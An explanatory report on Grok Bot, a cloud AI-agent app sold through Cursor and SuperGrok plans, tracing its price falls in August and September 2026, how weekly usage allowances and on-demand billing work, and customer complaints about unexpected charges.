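# Grok Bot's price cuts and its inclusion in Cursor and SuperGrok plans

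## What is Grok Bot, and who sells it?

Grok Bot is an app for assigning tasks to AI agents that work on a computer in the cloud. SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched it on 11 August 2026 together with Cursor, an AI coding tool whose maker SpaceX was then buying. At first, only subscribers to a few expensive plans could use it. About a month later, it was included in plans costing as little as $20 a month.

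An AI agent is a program built around a language model, the same kind of model that powers a chatbot. A chatbot returns text, which the user then has to act on. In an agent, the model picks an action, such as opening a web page or filling in a form. The surrounding software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next one. This loop runs until the job is done or a person has to step in. For example, a chatbot can draft a reminder to a late-paying customer for the user to paste into an email, while an agent with access to the right accounts can look up which customers are late, write to each of them and note in the company's records that it did so.

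Each agent in Grok Bot is called a Bot. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) defines a Bot as a worker that the user sets up for one job. Grok Bot is a separate app from Grok, the company's similarly named chatbot, and uses a different login. People sign in to Grok Bot with a Cursor account, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* (SpaceXSI is the AI unit's newer name).

### One job from start to finish

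The product's manual, Cursor's *Grok Bot*, suggests a sales task as a first job. The user messages a Bot to ask for this week's list of prospects from the company's customer database. The Bot should skip anyone the sales team is already contacting, research the top five companies, find the right people there and have draft emails ready for approval by the next morning.

A new Bot has no access to anything, so the user first has to give it access to the database. For some services, including Gmail and Slack, Grok Bot has a connector, a ready-made link that the user authorises once in a browser. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* recommends connectors where they exist because they are more reliable than clicking through a website. Where there is no connector, the Bot opens the site in its cloud computer's browser and operates it on screen by clicking and typing. It can therefore use services that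 have no interface for other software. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) made this a selling point at launch.

The language model does not receive the user's passwords. Users can store logins in a vault, and the system uses them to fill in sign-in forms. If a site requires a passkey or a CAPTCHA, the user takes control of the cloud computer, completes that step and hands control back. The computer then stays signed in for later jobs unless the site ends the session.

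The user can close the laptop while the Bot works, because the work happens in Cursor's data centres. The desktop or phone app is only for chatting, looking at results and giving approval. Users can watch the Bot's screen live or send a correction while it works. They can also message it to stop, but that does not undo what it has already done.

In this job the Bot only writes drafts, so nothing leaves the company before the user has read them. If the user had asked it to send the emails, a second model called Auto Review might have intervened. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* says this model checks sensitive actions and can hold them until the user agrees. Which actions it holds depends on the tool, the risk and the user's settings, so SpaceXSI advises people to tell each Bot its limits explicitly and to add rules for actions such as purchases and deletions. When a Bot started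 the work without the user, a request for approval expires after about half an hour, so one made overnight will probably go unanswered.

All this requires a lot of trust in the seller. TNW's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* reported, as a reason for caution, that Grok Build, a coding tool from the same group, had uploaded users' entire code repositories, including the passwords and keys stored in them.

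### Several Bots, and jobs that repeat

Users can run several Bots at once. SpaceXAI's staff often put one Bot in charge as a "chief of staff", with specialists under it for the inbox, expenses or recruiting. Bots can message one another, and a user can put two to six of them in a group chat. SpaceXAI's *Meet Grok Bot* includes a mock-up of an accounts department in which one Bot finds three new invoices and passes them to another. The second Bot compares them with the purchase orders, clears two and refers the third to a human colleague.

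All of a user's personal Bots share one cloud computer, though each has its own screen. This makes handovers easy because each Bot can use files the others have saved, and nobody has to sign in again. But a login given to an expenses Bot, for example, is also available to a recruiting Bot, so Cursor warns users not to treat separate Bots as a security barrier. Adding Bots doesn't always speed up work, either. Cursor recommends making one Bot responsible for each stage because parallel handovers lead to duplicated work.

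The user can demonstrate a recurring job instead of explaining it. "Teach a task" records up to ten minutes of the user working in the browser and turns the recording into a draft skill, a set of written instructions that any of the user's Bots can follow. A routine sets when one Bot runs the job, on a schedule or after an event such as a new Slack message. (SpaceXAI's launch post used "routine" for both skills and routines.) Each Bot can have up to 50 routines, which run whether or not the user is at a computer.

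It is hard to judge from the companies' published material how well a Bot performs after one demonstration. At launch, SpaceXAI quoted a sales employee who showed a Bot a workflow once and trusted it to run forever without checking the results. In its manual, Cursor instead tells users to add rules for failures, test the skill on harmless data and require approval for sending, buying and deleting. The manual is the safer guide, since the quotation comes from an advertisement.

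### Why an agent costs more to run than a chatbot

Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and the cost of running a model rises with the number of tokens. A simple chat question takes one call to the model. An agent calls the model at every turn of its loop, and each call has to include a record of what has happened so far so that the model can continue the job.

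The amount the model reads therefore grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 100,000 at the hundredth, and about 5 million over the whole job. A single chat question of the same size takes 1,000. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for Grok Bot, because real systems slow the growth by summarising old steps and reusing earlier computation. Operating websites through the screen adds more reading, because the model has to look at the page again as it changes. Auto Review also adds model calls.

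Grok Bot also gives each user a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on a larger server and keeps its files and logins between jobs. This machine stays on, whereas rival products typically assign a machine to each task, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, a site for programmers. Large companies can have machines shut down after 30 days without a message to a Bot, but Cursor leaves that setting off by default. An idle machine uses much less computing power than a busy one, so the model calls are probably the bigger expense, but a chatbot doesn't have the expense of a virtual machine at all.

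Chat use is also limited by how fast people can type and read, but routines are not. One account can hold up to 50 Bots, so in principle it could have 2,500 routines running day and night. Even one badly written routine can cause problems. Cursor cautions against routines that start at every new message in a channel, partly because of how much usage they consume.

The number of messages a customer sends is a poor guide to what that customer costs SpaceXSI. The company measures free trials of Grok Bot by agent steps and tokens instead, and warns that one big task can use up the entire trial. The cost also depends on the model. Grok Bot picks one for each task, sometimes from another company, and users cannot change it. SpaceXSI says the user's price per token stays the same when Grok Bot uses Opus 5.5, a model made by SpaceXSI's competitor Anthropic. If that model costs SpaceXSI more than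 its own, SpaceXSI presumably pays the difference.

### The companies and their plans

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed the Grok chatbot. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*).

The AI unit has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, Musk agreed to rename it SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Donald Trump urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gave no date for the change, but Moon's *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* (2026) used the new name nine days later.

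Cursor is a tool that helps programmers write and edit code with AI. Its maker is Anysphere, which usually trades under the tool's name and has belonged to SpaceX since 14 August 2026, three days after Grok Bot's launch. It brought SpaceX roughly 50,000 business customers, by the count in Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*

Both companies already sold subscriptions, but had not designed them for Grok Bot. The SuperGrok plans (SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy) gave subscribers more access to the Grok chatbot and extra features, such as a mode in which it reasons for longer before answering. AI Tools Atlas, a product directory, described the free version in March 2026 as limited but good enough for casual use. The Cursor plans offered help with coding. Individuals could choose Pro, Pro+ or Ultra, and groups of colleagues could choose Teams Standard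 or Teams Premium.

Grok Bot has never had a subscription of its own, so its entry price, leaving aside free trials, is the price of the cheapest plan that includes it. A programmer who already pays for Cursor gets Grok Bot at no extra charge when Cursor adds it to the plan, but someone who wants only Grok Bot has to buy a coding tool or a chatbot subscription along with it.

### Flat fees, allowances and meters

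A service like this can be priced like a mobile phone contract, with either a flat fee or metered billing. Under a flat fee, the customer pays the same every month regardless of use. Heavy users get a bargain, and the seller needs enough light users to make up for them. Under metered billing, the customer pays for each unit, as with calls charged by the minute. The seller can cover its costs at any level of use, but the customer cannot be sure of the bill in advance.

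An included allowance falls between the two. The customer pays a fixed price for a set amount of use, as with a phone contract that includes ten gigabytes of data, and once it runs out they either stop or pay extra. The seller can estimate the most a subscriber will cost it, and the fixed price is the least the customer will pay.

SpaceXSI sells Grok Bot for a fixed monthly price that includes a set amount of weekly usage, and it charges by the token for anything beyond that. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* described the same terms at launch, and they still apply now that the product is out of beta. On the Cursor plans, the extra usage is called on-demand usage.

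With this structure, the monthly price is only part of what a customer needs to know. A seller can shrink the weekly allowance without changing the price, so subscribers get less work for the same money. A cheaper plan with a small allowance can also end up costing more than an expensive one for someone who regularly exceeds the allowance.

Customers on Cursor plans can limit that risk. If they switch off on-demand usage, their Bots stop when the weekly allowance runs out and start again when it resets. They can also leave on-demand usage on and set a monthly cap, but the cap doesn't interrupt a job already running, so the bill can slightly exceed it.

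## How did the price of access fall in August and September 2026?

When Grok Bot launched on 11 August 2026, the cheapest plan that included it cost $120 a month. By the end of the month, the cheapest cost $20. SpaceXAI and Cursor had offered it only with their top plans, then added it to cheaper ones on 21 August and again about a week later. This worked like a price cut for new customers, but no plan's price was lowered, so people already paying $200 a month for Cursor Ultra still paid $200.

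### Three plans on launch day

At launch, SpaceXAI opened Grok Bot to subscribers on SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Large companies could only join a waiting list. SpaceXAI's site that day listed Cursor Ultra at $200 a month, Teams Premium at $120 per user and SuperGrok Heavy at $300, according to *xAI Website* (2026) by Tech Dev Notes, which logs changes to technology companies' web pages and apps. Existing subscribers to these plans paid nothing extra for Grok Bot.

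Later accounts of the launch price differ. Hall wrote in *SpaceXAI expands Grok Bot to iPad as access expands to cheaper plans*, an article for the Apple news site 9to5Mac, that Grok Bot "initially required a $300/month subscription". Constellation Research reported a starting price of $120 a month. Both figures are list prices, but they apply to different buyers.

The entry price was $120 per person, which companies paid for Teams Premium, the cheapest eligible plan. A team of five therefore paid $600. An individual who wanted a personal plan paid $200 for Cursor Ultra. The $300 price applied only to people who wanted Grok Bot through a subscription to the Grok chatbot.

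Grok users could get Grok Bot without paying $300 for SuperGrok Heavy. Because Grok Bot works with a Cursor account, someone on the $30 basic SuperGrok plan could have kept that plan and added Cursor Ultra, for a total of $230. Heavy made sense for people who already had it or also wanted its extra chatbot features.

SuperGrok Heavy subscribers also had to claim their access on a Cursor account. On 19 August, Cursor warned on its help pages that doing so could cancel a Cursor Pro or Pro+ plan the subscriber was already paying for, as Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026) recorded. Two days later, Cursor rewrote the instructions to say that linking the two accounts now added Grok Bot usage to the Cursor account and left any existing Cursor plan unchanged. Cursor also clarified that the link did not include a free Ultra plan.

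That last clarification suggests that some SuperGrok Heavy subscribers had been getting Cursor Ultra, or at least thought they were. If they did get it, the $300 plan was a better deal for programmers in those first ten days than it appears, because the two subscriptions cost $500 in total when bought separately.

People without an eligible plan could try Grok Bot for free, within limits. Cursor had documented this trial by 19 August, before the wider release of 21 August. The trial is a credit that the user has to spend within seven days. It never turns into a paid plan, and someone who cancels it cannot claim it again, according to the October version of Cursor's help page *Plans and billing*. Apple's App Store has a separate introductory offer that becomes a paid subscription unless the customer cancels before it ends.

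### The first expansion, on 21 August

Ten days after the launch, SpaceXAI included Grok Bot in the SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and Cursor Teams Standard plans. It announced the change in *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), and both companies changed their documentation the same day.

*Cursor editor pricing 2026*, an independent guide from Code Pipelines, lists mid-2026 prices of $60 a month for Cursor Pro+ and $40 for a Teams seat. It doesn't specify the type of Teams seat, but the $40 price must be for a Standard seat, because a Premium seat cost three times as much. The guide recommends checking current figures with Cursor. Token Plan, another price guide, also lists Pro+ at $60, so that figure is fairly reliable, but the $40 figure is less well supported.

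SpaceXAI's announcement gave no prices, and the cost of SuperGrok Plus at that date is harder to determine. The plan sits between SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy, so its price was between $30 and $300. A Grok user looking for the cheapest access could instead keep the $30 SuperGrok plan and add Cursor Pro+, for a total of $90, down from $230 at launch.

At launch, a team member needed a Premium seat to use Grok Bot. From 21 August, every member of a self-serve team, meaning one whose company had signed up online without going through a salesperson, had access on any seat. Before the change, a team of five on Standard seats would have had to pay $80 more a month to move one person to a Premium seat to try Grok Bot. After it, all five could use Grok Bot at no extra charge.

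Individual Cursor Pro subscribers still had to upgrade to get Grok Bot. Tech Dev Notes recorded that day that Cursor's help pages listed Grok Bot as included in Pro+ and Ultra but not in Pro. Pro subscribers could get it by paying $40 more a month for Pro+, whereas at launch they would have had to pay $180 more a month for Ultra.

As more plans included Grok Bot, more people had two subscriptions that covered it. Grok Bot uses whichever subscription provides more usage and does not combine the two, according to SpaceXAI's documentation as logged on 21 August in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). Subscribers still pay for both, so the second may add no Grok Bot usage.

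Cursor later published which plans count as equal for this purpose. Ultra matches SuperGrok Heavy, Pro+ matches SuperGrok Plus, and Pro matches the basic SuperGrok plan, which joined the list later in August. The Cursor plan costs a third less than the matching Grok plan at the top tier ($200 against $300) and the bottom tier ($20 against $30). It is therefore the better buy for someone who wants Grok Bot but not the chatbot or the coding tool.

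People who link a SuperGrok plan to a Cursor account cannot undo the link or move it to another account. Someone with separate Cursor accounts for work and private projects therefore has to choose the right one the first time.

### When did the $20 and $30 plans join?

The second expansion, in August, added the $20 Cursor Pro and $30 basic SuperGrok plans. It is harder to date than the first because Hall's article, published in early September, described Cursor Pro as eligible "now", which could suggest that the change had just happened.

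Neither plan qualified for Grok Bot at the start of 22 August. Early that morning, Tech Dev Notes logged a new version of Cursor's setup guide, which listed SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy as the only Grok plans users could link. It also listed the Cursor plans with Grok Bot, which were Pro+, Ultra and self-serve Teams, but not Pro.

Both plans qualified by 28 August, the date of an archived copy of SpaceXAI's launch post that lists them. SpaceXAI had edited the post but left its original date, 11 August, at the top. A reader unaware of the edit would wrongly conclude that Grok Bot was available for $20 from the first day. The original post listed only the three expensive plans, as MacRumors (2026) and Constellation Research reported at the time.

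The download link in the archived copy narrows the range of dates because it leads to version 0.28.0 of the desktop app. Tech Dev Notes listed the app at 0.27.0 early on 26 August (*Version Tracker*, 2026) and at 0.29.0 early on 28 August, so 0.28.0 was the newest version for about two days at most. If SpaceXAI's site links to the newest version, the archived page dates from those two days. The plans could have started including Grok Bot slightly earlier, since the link dates only the page.

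A thread on Cursor's user forum, *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, points to the same days. In it, one user quotes an email "sent out today" telling Pro subscribers that their plan now included Grok Bot. The thread begins with a bug report about version 1.3.2 of the app, which has to be the iPhone version because the desktop app had not reached 1.0. The iPhone app went from 1.3.1 to 1.4.0 between 26 and 28 August. The email must have gone out after the bug report, so it is unlikely to be older than 26 August.

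The change for Cursor Pro therefore most likely came between 26 and 28 August. Even without the archived launch post, there is good evidence that it came before September. In another forum thread, *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, online by 31 August, a Pro subscriber asks about Grok Bot usage that the billing page had marked "Included in Pro". A Cursor employee replies that Pro has its own weekly Grok Bot allowance.

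The evidence for basic SuperGrok is weaker because it comes mainly from the archived post. SpaceXAI listed the two plans together in that post, so it probably added them at the same time. Tech Dev Notes recorded that on 1 September Cursor removed its help page on linking SuperGrok Heavy and directed readers to a general SuperGrok page. This fits an August date but doesn't prove it, since Cursor could have made the same change when SuperGrok Plus became eligible. By 4 September the press had the full list of eligible plans, and *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot finally comes to Android users* (Sriram, 2026) named SuperGrok and Cursor Pro among them.

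The table puts the steps in order. Prices are for monthly billing.

| Date (2026) | Plan added | List price per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | SpaceXAI for the date, Hall for the price |
| 11 August | Cursor Ultra | $200 | Tech Dev Notes |
| 11 August | Cursor Teams Premium | $120 a seat | Tech Dev Notes |
| 21 August | SuperGrok Plus | Between $30 and $300 | SpaceXAI for the date |
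| 21 August | Cursor Pro+ | $60 | SpaceXAI for the date, Code Pipelines for the price |
| 21 August | Cursor Teams Standard | $40 a seat | SpaceXAI for the date, Code Pipelines for the price |
| 22–28 August, probably 26–28 | Cursor Pro | $20 | Archived launch post and the forum thread on On-Demand for the date, Hall for the price |
| 22–28 August | SuperGrok | $30 | Archived launch post for the date |
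| 3 September | Grok Enterprise and Cursor Enterprise | No list price; two weeks free | SpaceXAI |

The entry price fell from $120 to $40 a month on 21 August, and to $20 about a week later. For individual plans, it fell from $200 to $60 and then to $20. Token Plan lists Cursor Pro at $192 a year, or $16 a month, for customers who pay a year in advance.

The expansion did not include SuperGrok Lite, the cheapest Grok subscription, whose subscribers had to upgrade to use Grok Bot. By October, Cursor also accepted X Premium+, a paid subscription to Musk's social network X, and seats on Grok Business, the version of Grok for smaller companies. Neither option lowered the entry price. By November, after SpaceXSI had introduced its combined subscription, Cursor's *Plans and billing* called the older Cursor plans "legacy" plans.

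### Two free weeks for large companies

Large companies had been on the waiting list since launch. They got access on 3 September, when SpaceXAI released Grok Bot to customers of Grok Enterprise and Cursor Enterprise, the plans that companies negotiate with a salesperson. These customers could use it for free for the first two weeks.

The enterprise offer was the only step in August or September in which the sellers waived a charge for existing customers, and it was temporary. It was an introductory offer rather than a price cut, because enterprise customers had not been able to buy Grok Bot before. SpaceXAI gave no price for the period afterwards and referred companies to its sales staff. From mid-September, a large company's price depended on its contract, so it does not belong in a comparison of list prices.

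During the free weeks, a customer could invite its whole organisation, including people without a seat on its Grok or Cursor plan. This probably mattered more than the free usage. A company buys Cursor for its programmers, but SpaceXAI reported that the heaviest use of Grok Bot was outside engineering, in work such as sales, recruiting and finance. Many of the people most likely to want a Bot would therefore have had no seat. The offer let them start using one before the company decided whether to pay for them.

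The wait also had a practical reason, because a company with thousands of employees wants to control which of them can use such a tool, what its agents can reach on the network and what record they leave. SpaceXAI added these controls in the same release. Administrators had to switch Grok Bot on before anyone could use it.

As of October, employees could not bypass their company's decision with a personal subscription, because Cursor did not let people link their own SuperGrok plan to an Enterprise seat. Employees of small firms on self-serve teams could link one, but this gave them more usage only if the plan provided more than the seat did.

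### Android and iPad

In the same week, SpaceXAI released Grok Bot for Android and the iPad. The releases didn't change plan prices, and the new apps required the same subscriptions as the existing ones.

Accounts of the earlier platforms differ, as do accounts of the price. Hall described the original product as an app for the Mac and iPhone, and MacRumors, which like Hall's site covers Apple, reported on the same two systems. Constellation Research also listed Windows at launch, and Sriram noted that a Linux version came out before the Android one. So by the start of September, Grok Bot ran on all the main desktop systems but not all the main mobile ones.

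The lack of an Android app mattered less than it would for most services, because Bots work in the cloud. An Android owner with a Windows laptop could already give a Bot a job and collect the result. Away from the laptop, though, that person had no app for answering a Bot's approval requests, some of which expire. Android users who bought the $20 plan in its first week therefore got less out of it than iPhone users did.

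Cursor counts usage by account, so jobs started on a phone and on a desktop computer draw on the same weekly allowance. The free trial differed slightly between phone systems, as new Android users got only the ordinary trial credit and no equivalent of Apple's introductory offer.

### What three buyers would have paid

The price fell by different amounts for different buyers. The next table shows the price for a person who wants to stay with Grok's own plans, a person who buys an individual Cursor plan, and a team of five on Cursor Teams. Each pays monthly for the cheapest eligible plan of that kind.

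| Buyer | 11 August | 21 August | End of August | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGrok user | $300 | Price of SuperGrok Plus | $30 | $270 (90%) |
| Individual Cursor user | $200 | $60 | $20 | $180 (90%) |
| Team of five | $600 | $200 | $200 | $400 (67%) |

The SuperGrok user and the Cursor user both ended up paying a tenth of the launch price. The team's price fell by two-thirds on 21 August and did not fall again, because the plans added later were for individuals. Over a year, the SuperGrok user would save $3,240, the Cursor user $2,160 and the team $4,800.

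These figures apply to someone with no subscription. For people who already paid for Grok or Cursor, the relevant figure is the extra cost of adding Grok Bot. A Cursor Pro subscriber would have paid an extra $180 a month at launch, $40 from 21 August and nothing by the end of the month. A SuperGrok subscriber would have paid an extra $200 at launch, by adding Cursor Ultra, and later no more than $60, by adding Pro+, before the extra cost fell to zero. Five people on Teams Standard would have paid an extra $400 in total to move to Premium seats before 21 August, and nothing from that date.

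This group's plan arguably became better value. In July, $20 bought a Pro subscriber only a coding tool, but by September it bought the same tool and Grok Bot. Cursor described the Grok Bot allowance in its email as separate from coding usage, so the addition was not supposed to reduce what subscribers already had.

The changes also eventually made individual plans cheaper than a team plan. On launch day, five people would have paid $1,000 for individual Ultra plans or $600 for Teams Premium. After 21 August, five Pro+ plans cost $300, while five Standard seats on Teams cost $200. Once Cursor Pro included Grok Bot, five individual plans cost $100, half the price of the team plan. A small firm that only wanted Grok Bot could then save money with individual subscriptions. However, it would give up the central billing, shared sign-on and usage reports that Code Pipelines lists among the features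 of Teams, and each person might get a different amount of Grok Bot usage.

The price cuts were hardest on people who had bought an expensive plan in August just to get Grok Bot. Someone who subscribed to Cursor Ultra on launch day paid $200 for a month that ran to about 11 September, and Grok Bot was available for $20 well before then. That customer could move down to Pro, but Cursor's terms, at least as of October, gave no partial refund to subscribers who had used their plan and then downgraded mid-month. Ultra's larger weekly allowance was some compensation for customers who used it.

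## How much work did each plan pay for?

Each plan included a set amount of Grok Bot work per week. Cursor ranked the plans but gave no figure in dollars, tokens or hours. The best clue is one Cursor Pro subscriber's first day, which suggests that in late August the $20 plan included about $200 of use a week.

The rules below are for the SuperGrok and Cursor plans sold at the time, now called legacy plans. They still apply to customers who kept those plans, but The X Subscription of October 2026 has a single weekly pool for Grok, Grok Bot and Cursor.

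### What happens when the weekly usage runs out

A Bot's work counts first against the plan's weekly usage, which the app shows as a percentage. What happens at 100% depends on the account. In the forum thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a Cursor employee confirmed this order:

1. The plan's weekly usage pays until it runs out.
2. Any credits on the Cursor account pay next. Customers get these from referrals and promotions.
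3. On-demand usage pays for the rest, if the customer has switched it on.

If a customer has no credits and on-demand usage is off, the Bots stop until the weekly reset. Cursor's help page on Grok Bot billing leaves out credits and lists on-demand usage directly after weekly usage, so even a customer who had read it carefully could be surprised to see credits disappear.

On-demand usage is off by default on Cursor Pro, according to an employee's reply in the forum thread *What does this really mean?*. A Pro subscriber therefore has to opt in before paying more than $20 a month.

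Cursor subscribers also have two monthly allowances for coding, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. "Cursor Models" covers the group's own models, Grok and Composer. "Other Models" covers other companies' models, charged at those companies' prices. Unused allowance does not carry over.

Included usage resets weekly, while the on-demand limit resets each billing month. Someone who reaches the on-demand limit in the first week can't buy more Grok Bot use until the next billing month unless they raise the limit, but they still get their included usage each week. If a customer moves to a smaller plan midweek, Cursor subtracts what they have already used, so a heavy user may have nothing left until the weekly reset.

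Cursor still meters Grok Bot use for people who get it through a SuperGrok plan, and counts it separately from chatbot use. One SuperGrok Heavy subscriber wrote in the forum thread *Grok Bot Ultra users* that two and a half days of work had used 70% of the Grok Bot allowance but only 6% of the SuperGrok allowance. The subscriber could not use the remaining 94% of the SuperGrok allowance on Bots.

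### How big was the weekly usage?

Cursor describes weekly usage as "highest" on Ultra, "generous" but lower on Pro+, and lower still on Pro. Kharisma (2026), in *Grok Bot pricing 2026*, noted the day after launch that the product page listed only "extended limits on AI tokens". Kharisma was writing for eesel, which sells a competing AI product for customer support, but Cursor's own pages support this. In *Question about First-party models pool limits*, an employee told a customer who asked about the coding allowances that Cursor does not officially publish the exact multiplier between plans. Buyers therefore could not tell whether Ultra, which cost ten times as much as Pro, covered ten times as much work.

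The $200 estimate comes from the Pro subscriber who started the thread *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*. The subscriber had on-demand usage switched off and had started using Grok Bot that day. The Cursor dashboard showed $69.94 of Grok Bot use, and the app showed 35% of the weekly usage was gone. If 35% is worth $69.94, the whole week is worth about $200.

The subscriber was worried about a separate $20 monthly allowance for other companies' models. A Cursor employee replied that Grok Bot had not used any of that allowance and that the percentage in the app was the accurate measure of Grok Bot use. The employee did not comment on the $200 estimate.

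At that rate, a $20 plan included about $870 of Grok Bot use a month. This is the value shown to the customer, not what the work cost the company. The estimate comes from one account on one day and assumes that the percentage rises in proportion to the dollar figure. Rounding has little effect, since a true reading between 34.5% and 35.5% gives $197 to $203.

A rougher estimate for Ultra is about 835 million tokens a week. The subscriber who started the thread *Grok Bot Ultra users* had used 65% of the weekly allowance by the end of the first day, 84% by the second and 99% by the third. Over the second and third days, the Bots used about 284 million tokens, or 34% of the allowance. The thread's date is uncertain, but the subscriber had separate Grok Bot and Cursor allowances, so this was a legacy plan.

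About 84% of those tokens were cache reads, which are text the model had already processed and could reuse at a lower price. Kharisma gives Grok 4.6's standard price as $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, and Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists cache reads at $0.50 per million for models with those rates. If all the work ran on Grok 4.6 at these prices, the 284 million tokens would be worth at least $210, and the full week a little over $600.

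The Ultra estimate is about three times the Pro estimate, for ten times the price. This is weak evidence that Ultra was poor value, because some of the work probably ran on more expensive models, in which case Ultra's allowance was worth more than estimated. Both estimates could also be out of date, since SpaceXSI cut usage in November.

The Ultra subscriber's allowance lasted three days, and the SuperGrok Heavy subscriber was on course to run out in under four. The Pro subscriber would have run out in about three at the first day's pace. People whose allowance lasts all week have little reason to post about it, so these cases don't show what was typical, only that a $200 or $300 plan didn't guarantee a full week's work. One reader of the Ultra thread wrote that they had been about to buy the plan but no longer saw the point.

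### Why customers could not predict the cost of a job

Grok Bot's choice of model affects how quickly the weekly usage allowance runs out. Kharisma quoted launch documentation saying that "billing follows the actual serving model". The same job can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token, because one may need more tokens.

Usage records gave customers some idea of what had run. In another forum thread, *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a subscriber found entries for Claude Opus 5 and for Grok 4.6 in fast mode, though they had chosen neither. A second user counted 52 million Opus tokens by the time the weekly meter reached 38%.

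Disabling models in Cursor's code editor doesn't stop Grok Bot from using the Other Models allowance either. In *Custom model usage keeps rising when exclusively using Grok or Composer*, a customer called snowmead had disabled every model in the editor except two of the group's own, but the allowance kept falling. An employee replied that the setting applies only to the editor and that Grok Bot was one of the causes.

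Users have more control over how much the model has to read. A question costs more at the end of a long chat than in a new one, so staff told the Ultra subscriber to start a new conversation for each task. Several people in the thread had not known they could do this and had treated each Bot as a colleague with one continuous chat, as the product presents it. Deleting old chats saves nothing, because they cost nothing while nobody writes in them.

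Staff also recommended running routines less often. A routine that runs every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, and one that runs hourly runs 24 times.

Programmers may stretch their weekly Grok Bot usage the most by handing work to Cursor's coding agents, though this uses up their coding allowance faster. In *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, HarryMunro asked which allowance covers the coding agents that Grok Bot starts. An employee answered that they run in the customer's own Cursor account and use the regular coding allowance, while the conversation with the Bot uses the Grok Bot allowance. The customer can also tell Grok Bot which model these agents should use.

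### The complaint about paid use without warning

A customer started the thread on missing warnings in late August, around the time Cursor Pro was added. The customer did not name their plan but had on-demand usage switched on. They kept using Grok Bot after the weekly meter reached 100% and only later learned from the Cursor dashboard that they had been paying. The dashboard showed one on-demand total for all Cursor products, so it was not clear how much of the charge came from Grok Bot.

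The customer asked for a warning, ideally one the user must confirm before paid use begins, and for a bill split by product. An employee called the behaviour "working as intended", passed both requests to the product team and said there was no timeline.

The automatic switch has some merit, because people give Bots jobs to do while they are away, and a job that stops at 100% to ask for permission might sit unfinished all night. Individual customers had also agreed to on-demand usage in general. But the lack of a warning is more serious when customers are away, because nobody may be watching the meter when a routine passes 100% overnight. A warning at, say, 80% could have been sent without interrupting the job.

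The employee first suggested setting the on-demand limit to $0 to prevent any spillover, but corrected this later in the thread. A $0 limit stops paid charges but doesn't protect credits. The employee wrote that the only reliable protection was to watch the weekly meter and pause the Bot when it got close to 100%, which is a weak solution for a product meant to work unattended.

Another customer reported that Grok Bot had used up their Other Models allowance and on-demand budget, and that their Automations (coding agents that Cursor runs on a schedule) then froze until the end of the month. The customer had restricted the Automations to Cursor's own models to keep costs down. Staff passed on this complaint too and confirmed that customers could not restrict Grok Bot to one allowance.

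### The customer who lost $275 in credits

The most serious case is in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, because the customer's credits fell while they still had weekly usage left. An employee who replied said the customer was on Cursor Pro+. This probably happened over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, because the customer started long jobs on a Friday using version 0.30.0 of the desktop app, which was not yet out early on 28 August. Another user added a screenshot dated 1 September.

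The customer began with $275 in credits and had about $150 left by the end of Saturday. They put the loss at $100 with around 75% of the weekly usage used, though those balances imply a loss of about $125. The credits were gone by the time the meter reached 100%. They stopped falling when the customer stopped the Bot.

Cursor's explanation changed during the thread. An employee first said that the weekly usage had run out and that Cursor was expected to draw on credits next. The customer objected that both had fallen at the same time. The employee accepted this and suggested that ordinary Cursor use, such as cloud coding agents or Bugbot (Cursor's code-review tool), might be the cause. The customer replied that they had not used Cursor while trying Grok Bot.

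Coding agents started by a Bot would fit the pattern, since Cursor charges them to the regular plan. The customer had already used up the monthly allowance for other companies' models, so further Claude use outside the weekly usage would have come out of credits. But the customer said no such agents had run, and the employee had at first agreed. The cause is still unclear, but the customer was right about the timing, and other users reported the same thing with the meter at 30% and 38%.

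One user later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem "few days ago". The original customer cancelled and said the $275 had not come back. For at least some customers, Cursor did not maintain the separation it had promised in its email to Pro subscribers.

### How Teams seats differ

On launch day, only Premium seats included weekly usage. People on Standard seats could use the free trial or pay for on-demand usage, according to Kharisma. From 21 August, both seat types had a weekly allowance, according to Tech Dev Notes.

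Each Cursor seat probably has a weekly Grok Bot allowance, separate from its coding allowance, whose size depends on the type of seat. The coding allowances are monthly, while Cursor's help page says that a higher seat can raise a member's weekly usage. The page is ambiguous, though, because it also says that Grok Bot use draws on "the seat's usage allowance", which could mean that Grok Bot and coding share one allowance.

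Cursor's *Team Pricing* gives one of the few published ratios for the legacy plans. A Premium seat has five times the allowance of a Standard seat, for three times the price. Cursor doesn't say whether the fivefold allowance applies to Grok Bot as well as coding.

The bigger difference for a small company is that Teams has on-demand usage on by default. Cursor bills for it afterwards and applies one spending limit to the whole team, so one member's routines could presumably use up everyone's budget. An owner who never opens the settings may learn about the extra use from the invoice.

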